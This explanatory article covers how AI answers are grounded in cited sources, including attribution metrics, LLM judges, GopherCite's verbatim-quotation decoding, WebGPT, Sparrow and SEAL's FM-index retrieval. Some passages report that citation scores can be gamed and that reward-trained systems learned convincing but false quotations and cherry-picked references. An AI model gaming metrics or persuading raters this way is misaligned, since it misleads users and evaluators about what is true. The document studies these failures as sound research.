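# Grounding generated answers in retrieved evidence: attribution, constrained decoding over a corpus, and whether answers become checkable

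## What it means for an answer to be supported by a source, and how this is measured

In attributed question answering, a system outputs both an answer and a pointer to a source that supports it. The source comes from a *corpus*, a fixed collection of documents such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and the pointer usually leads to a *passage* of about 100 words. Large language models write fluent answers whether or not the facts are right, and a reader who gets only the answer has to search for evidence from scratch. An attached passage gives the reader at least something to check. Some systems also constrain the model's writing so that any text it presents as a quotation must appear word for word in the corpus.

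That control guarantees less than it may seem to. Understanding why requires knowing how these models produce text and what researchers count as support.

### How a model writes, and where its passages come from

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of these steps:

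P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Decoding turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable output overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation of A has probability 0.3 while the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the best sequence starting with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the most probable partial outputs at each step, and in this example a beam of two would have found the better sequence.

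In constrained decoding, the decoder sets the probability of every token that would break a given rule to zero at each step, then chooses among the rest. For quotations, Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, write the rule as an extra factor in the product above, equal to 1 if every quoted span occurs in the corpus and 0 otherwise. An FM-index, a compressed index that can list which tokens follow any given string in the corpus, makes this check fast enough to run at every token. Beam search matters more under such a rule than in free text, where a model can recover from a clumsy opening, because the opening of a quotation limits which endings the corpus allows.

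In *closed-book* answering, the model uses only what it learned in training. The standard alternative is *retrieve-then-read*. A separate search component ranks passages against the question, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and a model then writes the answer from the top few. In *post-hoc retrieval*, the model first answers closed-book, and the system then searches for a passage that fits the question and answer together.

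### Four properties that a citation may or may not have

Later benchmarks adopted the definition of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). In an example from the paper, a system is asked how old George Harrison was when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. It answers "25" and cites a Wikipedia passage that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968.

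A computer can check whether a quoted passage exists in the corpus by matching strings. A model that quotes from memory may produce a sentence that reads like Wikipedia but appears nowhere in it. Constrained decoding rules out this failure by construction, but not the others on this list.

A quotation can be genuine without supporting the answer. The passage in the example does support it, after a little subtraction. If the system had instead cited a genuine sentence about Harrison playing lead guitar for the Beatles, that sentence would not have established anyone's age.

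Whether an answer is supported is separate from whether it is true. If the corpus also held a fan page that misprinted 1943 as 1940, a system could answer "28" and cite that page, and its answer would be supported but false. The true answer, "25", would be unsupported if the system cited the sentence about the guitar.

The last property is influence, meaning whether the passage played any part in producing the answer. Harrison's dates are easy to find on the web, so a model could well have learned them in training, produced "25" without the passage and attached the passage afterwards. Under post-hoc retrieval, the passage certainly had no influence, since the answer exists before the search begins. Under retrieve-then-read, it may still have had none; one test is to change the birth year in the passage and see whether the answer changes too. *Faithfulness* is a good name for this property,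 but researchers often use the word to mean support. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, where they measure "claim-citation faithfulness", though they also point out that supplying a model with documents does not guarantee that it uses them.

A reader who only wants to confirm that Harrison was 25 can check the passage, however the model arrived at the number. Whether the passage influenced the answer matters when someone treats the citation as an account of where the answer came from, for example by correcting a document in the corpus and expecting the answers to change.

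### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues built their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), to assess only whether sources support an answer. Its basic unit is the *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time at which it holds. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, though it was false in 2005 and true in 2021. A proposition s, taken at time t, is attributable if the system provides some part P of the corpus along with s, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The first condition means that evidence in the corpus doesn't count unless the system points to it.

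In practice, answers can rarely be understood without their context. "He was 25 years old", for example, leaves out who and when. The framework therefore evaluates the *explicature*, the full proposition that the sentence conveys in context, which here is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Human raters first decide whether they can interpret the answer, and only then whether the source fully supports it.

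Applying the definition still takes a lot of judgment. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical editions. Under the definition's "chosen level of confidence", whoever writes the rating guidelines decides how much background knowledge is too much.

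The AIS framework deliberately does not assess whether a claim is true. Factuality is very hard to judge for all but the simplest claims, and Rashkin and colleagues prefer to assess source quality separately. The answer "28", supported by the misprinted fan page, would therefore pass AIS.

### Scoring one answer with one passage

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) turned the definition into a benchmark in *Attributed Question Answering*. A system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to a paragraph in Wikipedia as it stood in October 2021. The questions are real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset. Five raters judged each answer and its paragraph for 1,000 questions. A system's AIS score is the share of these questions for which a majority of raters found the answer both interpretable and fully supported by the paragraph.

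Human rating on that scale is expensive, so the benchmark also uses an automatic score, AutoAIS. It uses an 11-billion-parameter model trained for *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another. The model takes the passage as the premise and the question with its answer as the hypothesis, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The answer counts as supported if that number is 0.5 or higher.

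The table gives the best system of each kind. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring the citation.

| Arrangement | Exact match | AutoAIS | Human AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Post-hoc retrieval, 64 training examples | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Model generates the answer and a web address | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

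The system with the highest exact match score has the worst-supported answers, and it scores well above the system with the best-supported answers. Across all the systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested, exact match and human AIS correlated at only 0.45. This is partly because exact match penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference or are newer than it, as well as second valid answers to ambiguous questions.

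AutoAIS tracked the human scores much better, with a correlation of 0.96 between systems. On single questions the correlation was far lower and varied from system to system. Bohnet and colleagues also tried using AutoAIS to choose the passage from the 50 that the search returned. This raised human AIS for retrieve-then-read from 65.5 to 71.4. However, using the same metric to choose the evidence and grade the result inflates the score, and the systems that used AutoAIS this way had lower human scores than their AutoAIS scores would have predicted.

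### Scoring a longer answer with several citations

Support is easier to measure when there is one answer and one passage. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers of several sentences, where each sentence may cite up to three 100-word passages. ALCE also uses an NLI model, written φ(premise, sentence), which outputs 1 if the premise entails the sentence and 0 otherwise.

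*Citation recall* gives a sentence a score of 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* scores each citation to catch irrelevant ones. A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage alone does not entail the sentence, but the sentence's other citations together do. A citation gets 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

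Suppose an answer about Harrison has three sentences. The first names his debut album and cites P1, which says the same. The second gives his age and cites P2, which has both dates, and P3, which is about his guitars. The third claims that critics admired the album and cites P4, a list of the musicians who played on it.

| Sentence | Citation | φ(citation alone) | φ(the sentence's other citations) | Citation precision | Sentence recall |
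|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | P2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | P3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | P4 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/4. P3 fails because it is irrelevant, and P4 fails because its sentence has recall 0, which disqualifies every citation attached to it.

If P3 had also contained both dates, it would have scored 1, because ALCE does not penalize redundant citations. People often cite two sources for an important claim, and readers may welcome this. If P2 had contained only the birth date and P3 only the release date, both would have scored 1, because the sentence would not be supported without both passages. But if P2 supported the whole sentence and P3 supported only half of it, P3 would score 0, though a human rater might well give it credit.

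Citation scores are also easy to game. A system can get near-perfect citation recall and precision by returning the top search result as its answer and citing that same passage. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure fluency and correctness. On ELI5, a set of how and why questions from Reddit, they measure correctness as the share of reference claims that the answer covers. ChatGPT with five retrieved passages covered 12.0% of the claims, with a citation recall of 51.1%. When it answered without retrieved passages and citations were added afterwards, it covered 18.6% of the claims, but its answers were much harder to check, with a citation recall of 15.5%.

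### How far automatic judges agree with people

All of these automatic scores inherit the judging model's errors. Gao and colleagues compared their scores with human judgments and found 85.1% agreement on recall and 77.6% on precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Agreement on precision was lower partly because of the half-supporting citations just described.

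Later evaluators often replaced the NLI model with a general language model prompted to act as judge, and some moved from scoring sentences to scoring single claims. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) traces this shift. *CiteEval* (2025) introduces a metric that correlates better with human ratings than earlier metrics, but warns against treating it as a substitute for human judgment. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much the newer judges help overall, because exact agreement with people ranges from 56% to 95%.

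The 56% agreement comes from the largest comparison, made for the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search technology backed by the US standards institute NIST. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had NIST assessors and GPT-4o grade the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage as full, partial or no support. GPT-4o generally gave higher grades. It found no support in 1,211 pairs, while the assessors found none in 2,338. On other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%, perhaps partly because of anchoring. The two sets of grades still ranked the 45 competing submissions in much the same order (a rank correlation above 0.79). Bohnet and colleagues had likewise found AutoAIS usable for comparing systems but less reliable on individual cases.

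Mistakes by the human assessors explain part of the gap. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic.

Smaller studies report closer agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns medical claims backed by verbatim quotations, two annotators each agreed with the judge on about 90% of 70 pairs, and with each other on 91%. Neither annotator downgraded any pair that the judge had called fully supported, and in most disagreements the judge gave partial support where a person gave full. A check of 200 statements in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.706,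 with the paper's own authors as annotators. GPT-5 Mini, tested on 1,000 pairs for the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), reached a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814 against human labels. Those scores are decent, but the track also used the model to supply 7,961 labels for which it had no human judgment.

Part of the variation in agreement between judges and human annotators depends on who labels the claims and which claims they label. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators who had labelled separate samples. The judges agreed with one annotator 90% to 95% of the time and with the other 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 alone flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

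The type of question matters even more, at least for scorers that need less compute. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight of these scorers on four datasets with human labels. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported pair above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. A standard NLI model scored 0.90 on short factual answers and 0.53 on one set of long answers. The best scorer on those long answers, at 0.91, was BERTScore, which measures similarity between texts and does not test for entailment. Length alone does not explain the NLI model's drop, since the same model came first on a different set of long answers. A purpose-built checker scored 0.85 where the standard model failed, so the failure does not rule out NLI as a method. Ding and colleagues did not test the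 much larger model behind AutoAIS, but their results are a good reason not to assume that a check that works on short answers also works on long ones.

A prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided the collapse, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 at roughly a hundred times the cost. On a sample of 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Agreement between two strong models is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is right. Taking a vote among several judges does not solve this, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), because each model has its own idiosyncratic threshold and a majority vote does not tie the result to the truth. Somebody still has to label a sample by hand. For research reports, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) add in *Deep Research, Shallow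 Evaluation* that these labels should come from experts and should address citations directly. The common shortcut of asking people which of two reports they prefer gives little evidence of whether the citation score works.

### Why two good averages can hide a bad overlap

Suppose that a system's answers are correct 70% of the time and supported 80% of the time. What a user wants is an answer that is both, and the two averages do not give that share. Out of 100 questions, 30 answers are wrong and 20 lack support. If the 20 all fall among the 30, then 70 answers are correct and supported. If the two groups do not overlap, 50 answers have one defect or the other and only 50 are good. In general, for a correct share A and a supported share S,

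max(0, A + S − 1) ≤ share that is both ≤ min(A, S).

Multiplying the averages gives 56%, but there is little reason to expect correctness and support to be independent, as this calculation assumes. Finding the right passage helps with both, which raises the share of answers that are both correct and supported. Correct answers from memory that match no passage, and wrong answers copied from a misleading one, lower that share.

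Errors by the judge widen the range. If an automatic judge mislabels up to 10% of the answers, and its errors could all be in the same direction, the true share of supported answers could be from 70% to 90%, and the share with both qualities from 40% to 70%.

The ranges can be even wider on real systems. The retrieve-then-read system of Bohnet and colleagues had 41.1% exact match and 66.3% AutoAIS, so the share of its answers that passed both tests could be anywhere from 7.4% to 41.1%. At least a quarter of its answers had a supporting passage but failed to match the reference, and the averages don't show how many of those were wrong and how many were just phrased differently. Scoring each answer on both tests would give the exact overlap without any new labels, and anyone can do this because Bohnet and colleagues released every system's responses with their ratings.

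## GopherCite, which quotes word for word from documents it has been shown

GopherCite is an early system that enforces word-for-word quotation. DeepMind built it in 2022 from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and trained it to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. The company's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), shows both models' answers to a question about how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1980 and, incorrectly, 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives the years 1932 and 1980.

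### The answer comes before the quotation

GopherCite is a form of retrieve-then-read. It sends the question unchanged to Google Search, takes up to ten of the resulting pages, and shows the model one page at a time, cut to fit the few thousand tokens it can read. The model then writes its answer and evidence as a single string containing a claim, the title of a page, and a quotation from that page, in that order. Percent signs and brackets mark where each field begins and ends. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) calls this format "inline evidence". For a question about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that mentions the talking Great Dane.

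The order of the fields determines what can depend on what. If q is the question and c is the text of the pages shown,

P(answer, evidence | q, c) = P(answer | q, c) × P(evidence | answer, q, c)

GopherCite writes its answer before the quotation, so the answer can depend on the pages it has been shown but not on the quotation. This order lets developers score an answer without its evidence, or supply an answer and have the model look for a quotation to support it. But the quotation may justify an answer that the model reached in some other way, and Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that it reflects the model's actual reasons.

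### The constraint, state by state

A finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states, enforces the quotation. It changes state when it reads the marks around each field, and each state has its own rule for the next token.

| State | Tokens the model may write next |
|---|---|
| Start | Any |
| Inside the claim | Any |
| Claim finished | Only the mark that opens a title |
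| Inside the title | Only tokens that reproduce the title of a supplied page |
| Title finished | Only the mark that opens a quotation |
| Inside the quotation | Only tokens that begin, continue or end a string found in the supplied pages |
| Quotation finished | Any, including the mark that opens a new claim |

Suppose a page contains the sentence "Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics in 1932 and 1980", and the model has opened a quotation and copied the sentence as far as "Olympics in". If that string occurs only once, the model can only continue with "1932" or end the quotation. The decoder blocks "1936" even if the model assigns it a high probability. The decoder doesn't check the claim in the same way, so the model could answer that Lake Placid hosted the Games three times and still quote this sentence as evidence.

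The decoder needs no FM-index because it only searches the text the model has been shown. It guarantees only that the quoted words occur in a page the search engine returned, and they may not be adjacent there. Some of the examples that Menick and colleagues wrote at the start of the project join separate fragments with an ellipsis, and in one of them a heading about mainland Europe is followed directly by a line from further down the page.

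The enforcement was also imperfect during training because the constrained decoder was an incomplete prototype, so Menick and colleagues added a penalty for outputs with a wrong title, an altered quotation or no quotation. Any system that can discard bad outputs could get much of the same guarantee by checking each finished quotation against its page, which is easy to do.

### Training the model to choose good quotations

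The mask does not determine which sentence the model should quote. To teach the model to choose, Menick and colleagues first gave the original Gopher a few worked examples and had it produce tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Paid raters judged whether the answers were plausible and supported, and the researchers then fine-tuned Gopher on 5,151 question-and-answer pairs that met both criteria.

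This fine-tuning lasted only 60 steps, because the researchers wanted to keep the variety of the original model's outputs. With the constraint switched off, the model still copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time on new questions, so the constraint was needed only for the rest.

Menick and colleagues then trained a reward model, a smaller language model of 7 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used 33,242 rated comparisons, and also trained it to predict whether raters would call an answer plausible and supported. They gave it the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the surrounding page, so that it would have the same information as the human raters. As a result, neither the model nor the raters could detect when the next sentence on the page contradicted the quoted one.

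The researchers trained the language model with reinforcement learning for 520 steps to produce answers that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The system also uses the scores for reranking. The language model writes up to 64 candidate answers from the different pages, and the system shows the user the one with the highest score.

### How often the quotation supported the answer

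In the evaluation, raters judged whether an answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They could not look anything up, but they had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. This differs from the AIS framework, which does not consider whether an answer is true.

The test sets were small. Menick and colleagues filtered Natural Questions to remove overlap with the training data and reported results on the 115 questions for which every system had ratings. For ELI5, they kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link and reported results on 121. This filter favours questions that a source can answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority of raters found both plausible and supported.

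| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer with its Wikipedia paragraph | 83.5 | – |
| Reference answer with the most similar sentence in the article | 51.3 | – |
| Reference answer with a random sentence from the article | 3.5 | – |
| GopherCite, fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| GopherCite, fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
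| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 (best of 64) | 66.9 (best of 16) |

GopherCite's 90% confidence intervals extend 6 to 8 points either way, so its best score on Natural Questions is hard to distinguish from that of the reference answers.

The random-sentence row is the clearest evidence that a genuine quotation may not support the answer it accompanies. It pairs the dataset's own answers with random sentences from the right articles, and raters accepted only 3.5% of the pairs. GopherCite had to quote word for word whether it showed its first answer or its best of 64, so the 30-point rise on Natural Questions came from picking better candidates. Reinforcement learning helped when the model had one attempt, but with reranking it did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone on Natural Questions, possibly because it had made the candidates more alike.

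DeepMind's announcement describes the 80% as the share of questions that GopherCite answers "correctly" and with satisfactory evidence, but the ratings don't establish that the answers were correct. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers, told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the team had no good estimate of how many plausible and supported answers were actually correct, though he thought false ones were "quite infrequent". Without accuracy scores for the same model on the same questions with and without quotations, we can't tell how much quoting reduced its accuracy.

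### Does the constraint itself do harm?

Two of the baselines on ELI5 might suggest that it does. Both used the original Gopher, prompted with a few examples and not fine-tuned. When Gopher wrote its own quotations under the constraint, raters judged 20.7% of its answers (25 of 121) plausible and supported. When it wrote only an answer, and a program then chose the passage from the page that shared the most wording with that answer, raters judged 42.1% (51 of 121) plausible and supported. The confidence intervals do not overlap.

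The gap is real, but the constraint was far from the only difference:

- The prompts were different, so the answers were too.
- The text-matching baseline drew eight answers, one for each of the top eight search results, and kept the one with the second-highest overlap, a rule that Menick and colleagues chose because it had earned the best human ratings in development. They describe no such selection for the constrained baseline.
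- Text matching always returned whole sentences, two more than the answer contained, while the model could stop its quotation anywhere.

Both methods also produced verbatim evidence, since the matching program copied its text from the page. The comparison therefore shows that a prompted model was bad at choosing quotations as it wrote, and that constrained decoding is not the only way to get genuine ones. To measure the effect of the constraint, someone would have to run the same prompt with the mask on and off, and Menick and colleagues report no such test. (Researchers later compared three ways of attaching a quotation in a system called FullCite.)

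There is a theoretical reason to doubt that masking was the main culprit. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write Zₜ for the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by Zₜ, so for any complete output y that obeys the rule,

P_constrained(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(y)

Every Zₜ is at most 1, so the mask never makes a permitted output less likely. In experiments on reasoning tasks with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that the losses people blame on constrained decoding came largely from mismatched prompts and output formats. They did not test quotation, but the inequality also holds for it. In GopherCite, the model finishes its claim before masking of the quotation starts, so for a given prompt the mask does not affect the answer in a single attempt.

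Masking can still lower the rate of support. Suppose that without it, a model would write a good verbatim quotation 30% of the time, a slightly garbled but convincing one 50% of the time, and an irrelevant verbatim one 20% of the time. Raters might accept the first two kinds, which make up 80% of the total. The mask replaces the garbled quotations with verbatim ones, which may be good or irrelevant. The good share can't fall below 30%, but it could end up well below 80%. How much this affected the 20.7% baseline is unknown. The quotation format was still workable, because the fine-tuned model reached 36.4% with it on a single attempt.

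### Refusing the doubtful questions

GopherCite can also decline to answer, replacing its best candidate with "I don't know" if that candidate's reward score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of questions it attempts, and should raise the quality of the remaining answers. Menick and colleagues found that when GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, about 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and about 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. Thresholds on the reward score worked better than thresholds on the probability that the language model gave to its own answer.

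These gains have a price that the percentages hide. Per 100 questions, using the rounded figures:

| | Good answers shown | Bad answers shown | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

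On Natural Questions, the system withholds more good answers than bad ones. That may still be sensible where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Withholding answers looks better on ELI5, where more of them are bad. The system's 90% also exceeds the 83.5% for the reference answers, but those had to cover every question, and Menick and colleagues did not test how well people would do if they could skip some.

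### When a supported answer is false

The reward model learned to predict what raters find convincing, so a threshold on its score does little to filter out false answers with convincing quotations. Menick and colleagues looked for such answers using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit answers based on misconceptions. In one evaluation, raters judged the answers together with their quotations. In another, raters saw the answers without quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether each was truthful and whether it was informative.

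| System | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no quotations | – | 31.0 | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| GopherCite, fine-tuned, best of 16 | 59.3 | 22.4 | 96.9 | 22.2 |

Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful according to a separate set of ratings, so at least 36.9% were rated plausible and supported but untruthful. Adding search and quotations barely changed the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. Gopher was truthful more often overall because it avoided the question more often, which the benchmark counts as truthful. TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, so these rates are weak evidence about performance on everyday questions.

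GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported, though their comments suggest they knew neither was literally true.

Some of these failures come from a loose standard of support. The page on Red Bull reports a slogan, so a strict rater could reasonably say it doesn't support the claim that the drink gives people wings. A stricter standard would not help with the misprinted birth year in the Harrison example, because the source itself states the wrong year.

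The requirement to quote makes the problem worse. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a system that must quote has nothing to support the true answer. GopherCite can do well when someone has debunked the myth. For example, it answered that people use all of their brain and quoted an article saying so. The inequality from Nguyen and colleagues has the same limit, because it protects a correct output only if the rule permits that output. Here the correct output is a true answer with a supporting quotation, and sometimes no such quotation exists.

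The same difficulty affects many ordinary claims. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" with quotations, a system would need the occupations of every president. A single quotation can also mislead by omission, for example by reporting one study but not several failed replications. Irving told Filan that there is "no sense in which one quote is enough", and that the longer-term plan was to have models answer each other with competing quotations.

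### WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

A few months before GopherCite, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. One of the browser's commands saves a quotation, but only if the text appears on the current page, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. This enforces almost the same rule as GopherCite's mask, but it rejects a bad quotation after the model has written it. WebGPT also collects its quotations first and then writes an answer from them, often with several citations, whereas GopherCite writes the answer before the quotation.

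On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, far above GopherCite's scores. The gap can't be attributed to the reversed order alone, because the two systems also used different base models and different raters. OpenAI also asked its raters to judge whether sources were trustworthy, which GopherCite's training did not address. Nakano and colleagues think this emphasis on reliable sources and the search engine's filtering both helped. They also warn that their training rewards cherry-picked references, and that citations make answers look more authoritative than they deserve.

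Google's LaMDA, a dialogue system from January 2022, gives web addresses instead of quotations, so a reader has to follow the link and find the relevant sentence. It drafts a reply, searches for evidence on the draft's claims and then rewrites it. In an example from *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The search found no support for this, and the final reply mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement instead, with a link. Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world. Its "citation accuracy" of 65% measures how often a reply that needed a link included one.

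DeepMind soon dropped generated quotations. Six months after GopherCite, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented Sparrow, a dialogue system that writes a search query. A program then copies up to 500 characters from a result. The model reads this fragment before it replies, and the user sees the same fragment as evidence. Because the program copies the text, it is genuine without any constraint on the model's writing. Raters found 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence plausible and supported. Unlike GopherCite, Sparrow cannot pick out the exact words that support an answer, and it shows whatever text surrounds the search engine's snippet.

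## SEAL, which searches a corpus by generating text that occurs in it

SEAL, a system from Meta AI, searches the corpus itself, whereas GopherCite can only quote from pages that Google Search has already found. Given a question, a language model writes short strings that a relevant passage might contain, and a constraint ensures that each string occurs somewhere in the corpus. SEAL then returns the passages that contain the best strings. In *Autoregressive Search Engines*, Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022) tested it on a copy of Wikipedia divided into about 21 million passages.

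GopherCite's decoder only has to search the few pages it is given. SEAL's corpus has roughly 2.1 billion tokens, and scanning them all before every new token would be too slow. SEAL therefore needs an index that lists the permitted next tokens directly.

### Prefix trees, and why they are costly for quotations

SEAL is based on *generative retrieval*, in which a model is given a question and generates an identifier for a relevant document. Conventional neural search instead represents the question and each document as vectors (lists of numbers) and compares them. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced generative retrieval with a system called GENRE, which uses the titles of Wikipedia pages as identifiers.

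A *prefix tree* prevents GENRE from inventing titles. Each branch of the tree is a token, and each path from the root spells out a title. If the only titles were "George Harrison", "George Washington" and "George Washington Carver", the model could follow "George" only with "Harrison" or "Washington". After "Washington", it could stop or write "Carver".

The tree for all of Wikipedia's roughly six million titles has about 17 million internal nodes and takes up 600 MB, while vectors for the same pages take up about 24 GB. Search time depends on the number of beams and the length of the titles, which average six tokens, but not on the number of titles. The constraint also makes GENRE more accurate at matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia page. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.1 with the constraint and 79.6 without it.

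A prefix tree can also hold whole passages. *Self-Retrieval* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds one for about a million passages of up to 200 words. The model writes a title and then the opening of a passage. Once only one passage fits, the model stops and a program fills in the rest. The model generates much less text this way, but it has to reproduce the passage's opening even if the relevant sentence comes at the end. Tang and colleagues therefore train it to reproduce every passage in the corpus from any one of its sentences.

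Quotations are harder to store in a tree because they can start anywhere in a passage. A tree for SEAL's corpus would need a path for each of 2.1 billion starting points, instead of one for each of 21 million passages. Even if every path stopped after ten tokens, most would probably end in a node of their own. At about 26 bytes per node, as in GENRE's tree, those end nodes alone would take up about 55 GB, while SEAL's whole index takes up 8.8 GB.

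### How an FM-index finds a string

SEAL uses an FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini invented in 2000. Geneticists use such indexes to find where short pieces of DNA belong in a genome. SEAL treats each token as a character and joins the documents into one long string, with a separator between them.

Bevilacqua and colleagues illustrate the index with the string CABAC. They first add an end marker, `$`, which sorts before every letter. They then write out every rotation of the result, moving characters from the front to the back, and sort the rotations alphabetically.

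| Row | Sorted rotation | First column | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `$CABAC` | `$` | C |
| 2 | `ABAC$C` | A | C |
| 3 | `AC$CAB` | A | B |
| 4 | `BAC$CA` | B | A |
| 5 | `C$CABA` | C | A |
| 6 | `CABAC$` | C | `$` |

The first column reads `$AABCC` and the last reads `CCBAA$`. Three facts about the table make searching possible:

- Rows that begin with the same string are next to each other, so the occurrences of any string correspond to a single range of rows.
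- The character in the last column comes immediately before the one in the first column in the original text, because a rotation wraps around.
- The first A in the last column is the same A in the text as the first A in the first column, the second matches the second, and so on for every character. In both columns, the order of the As depends on the text that follows them.

The search for "AC" starts with its last character, C, which begins rows 5 and 6. The last column of those rows contains one A, in row 5, so one of the two Cs has an A before it. That A is the second in the last column, so it corresponds to the second A in the first column, which is in row 3. The range is now just row 3, which begins with "AC", so the string occurs once.

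The general step takes a range of rows from a to b for some string and finds the range for the same string with a character x added in front. Pockrandt, Ehrhardt and Reinert (2016), in *EPR-dictionaries*, give the rule, which in slightly different notation is

new range = [less(x) + occ(x, a − 1) + 1, less(x) + occ(x, b)]

Here less(x) is the number of characters in the text that sort before x, and occ(x, i) is the number of times x appears in the first i entries of the last column. Adding A in front of C gives a range from 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to 1 + 2 = 3, which is row 3 again. If the start of the new range is greater than its end, the string does not occur.

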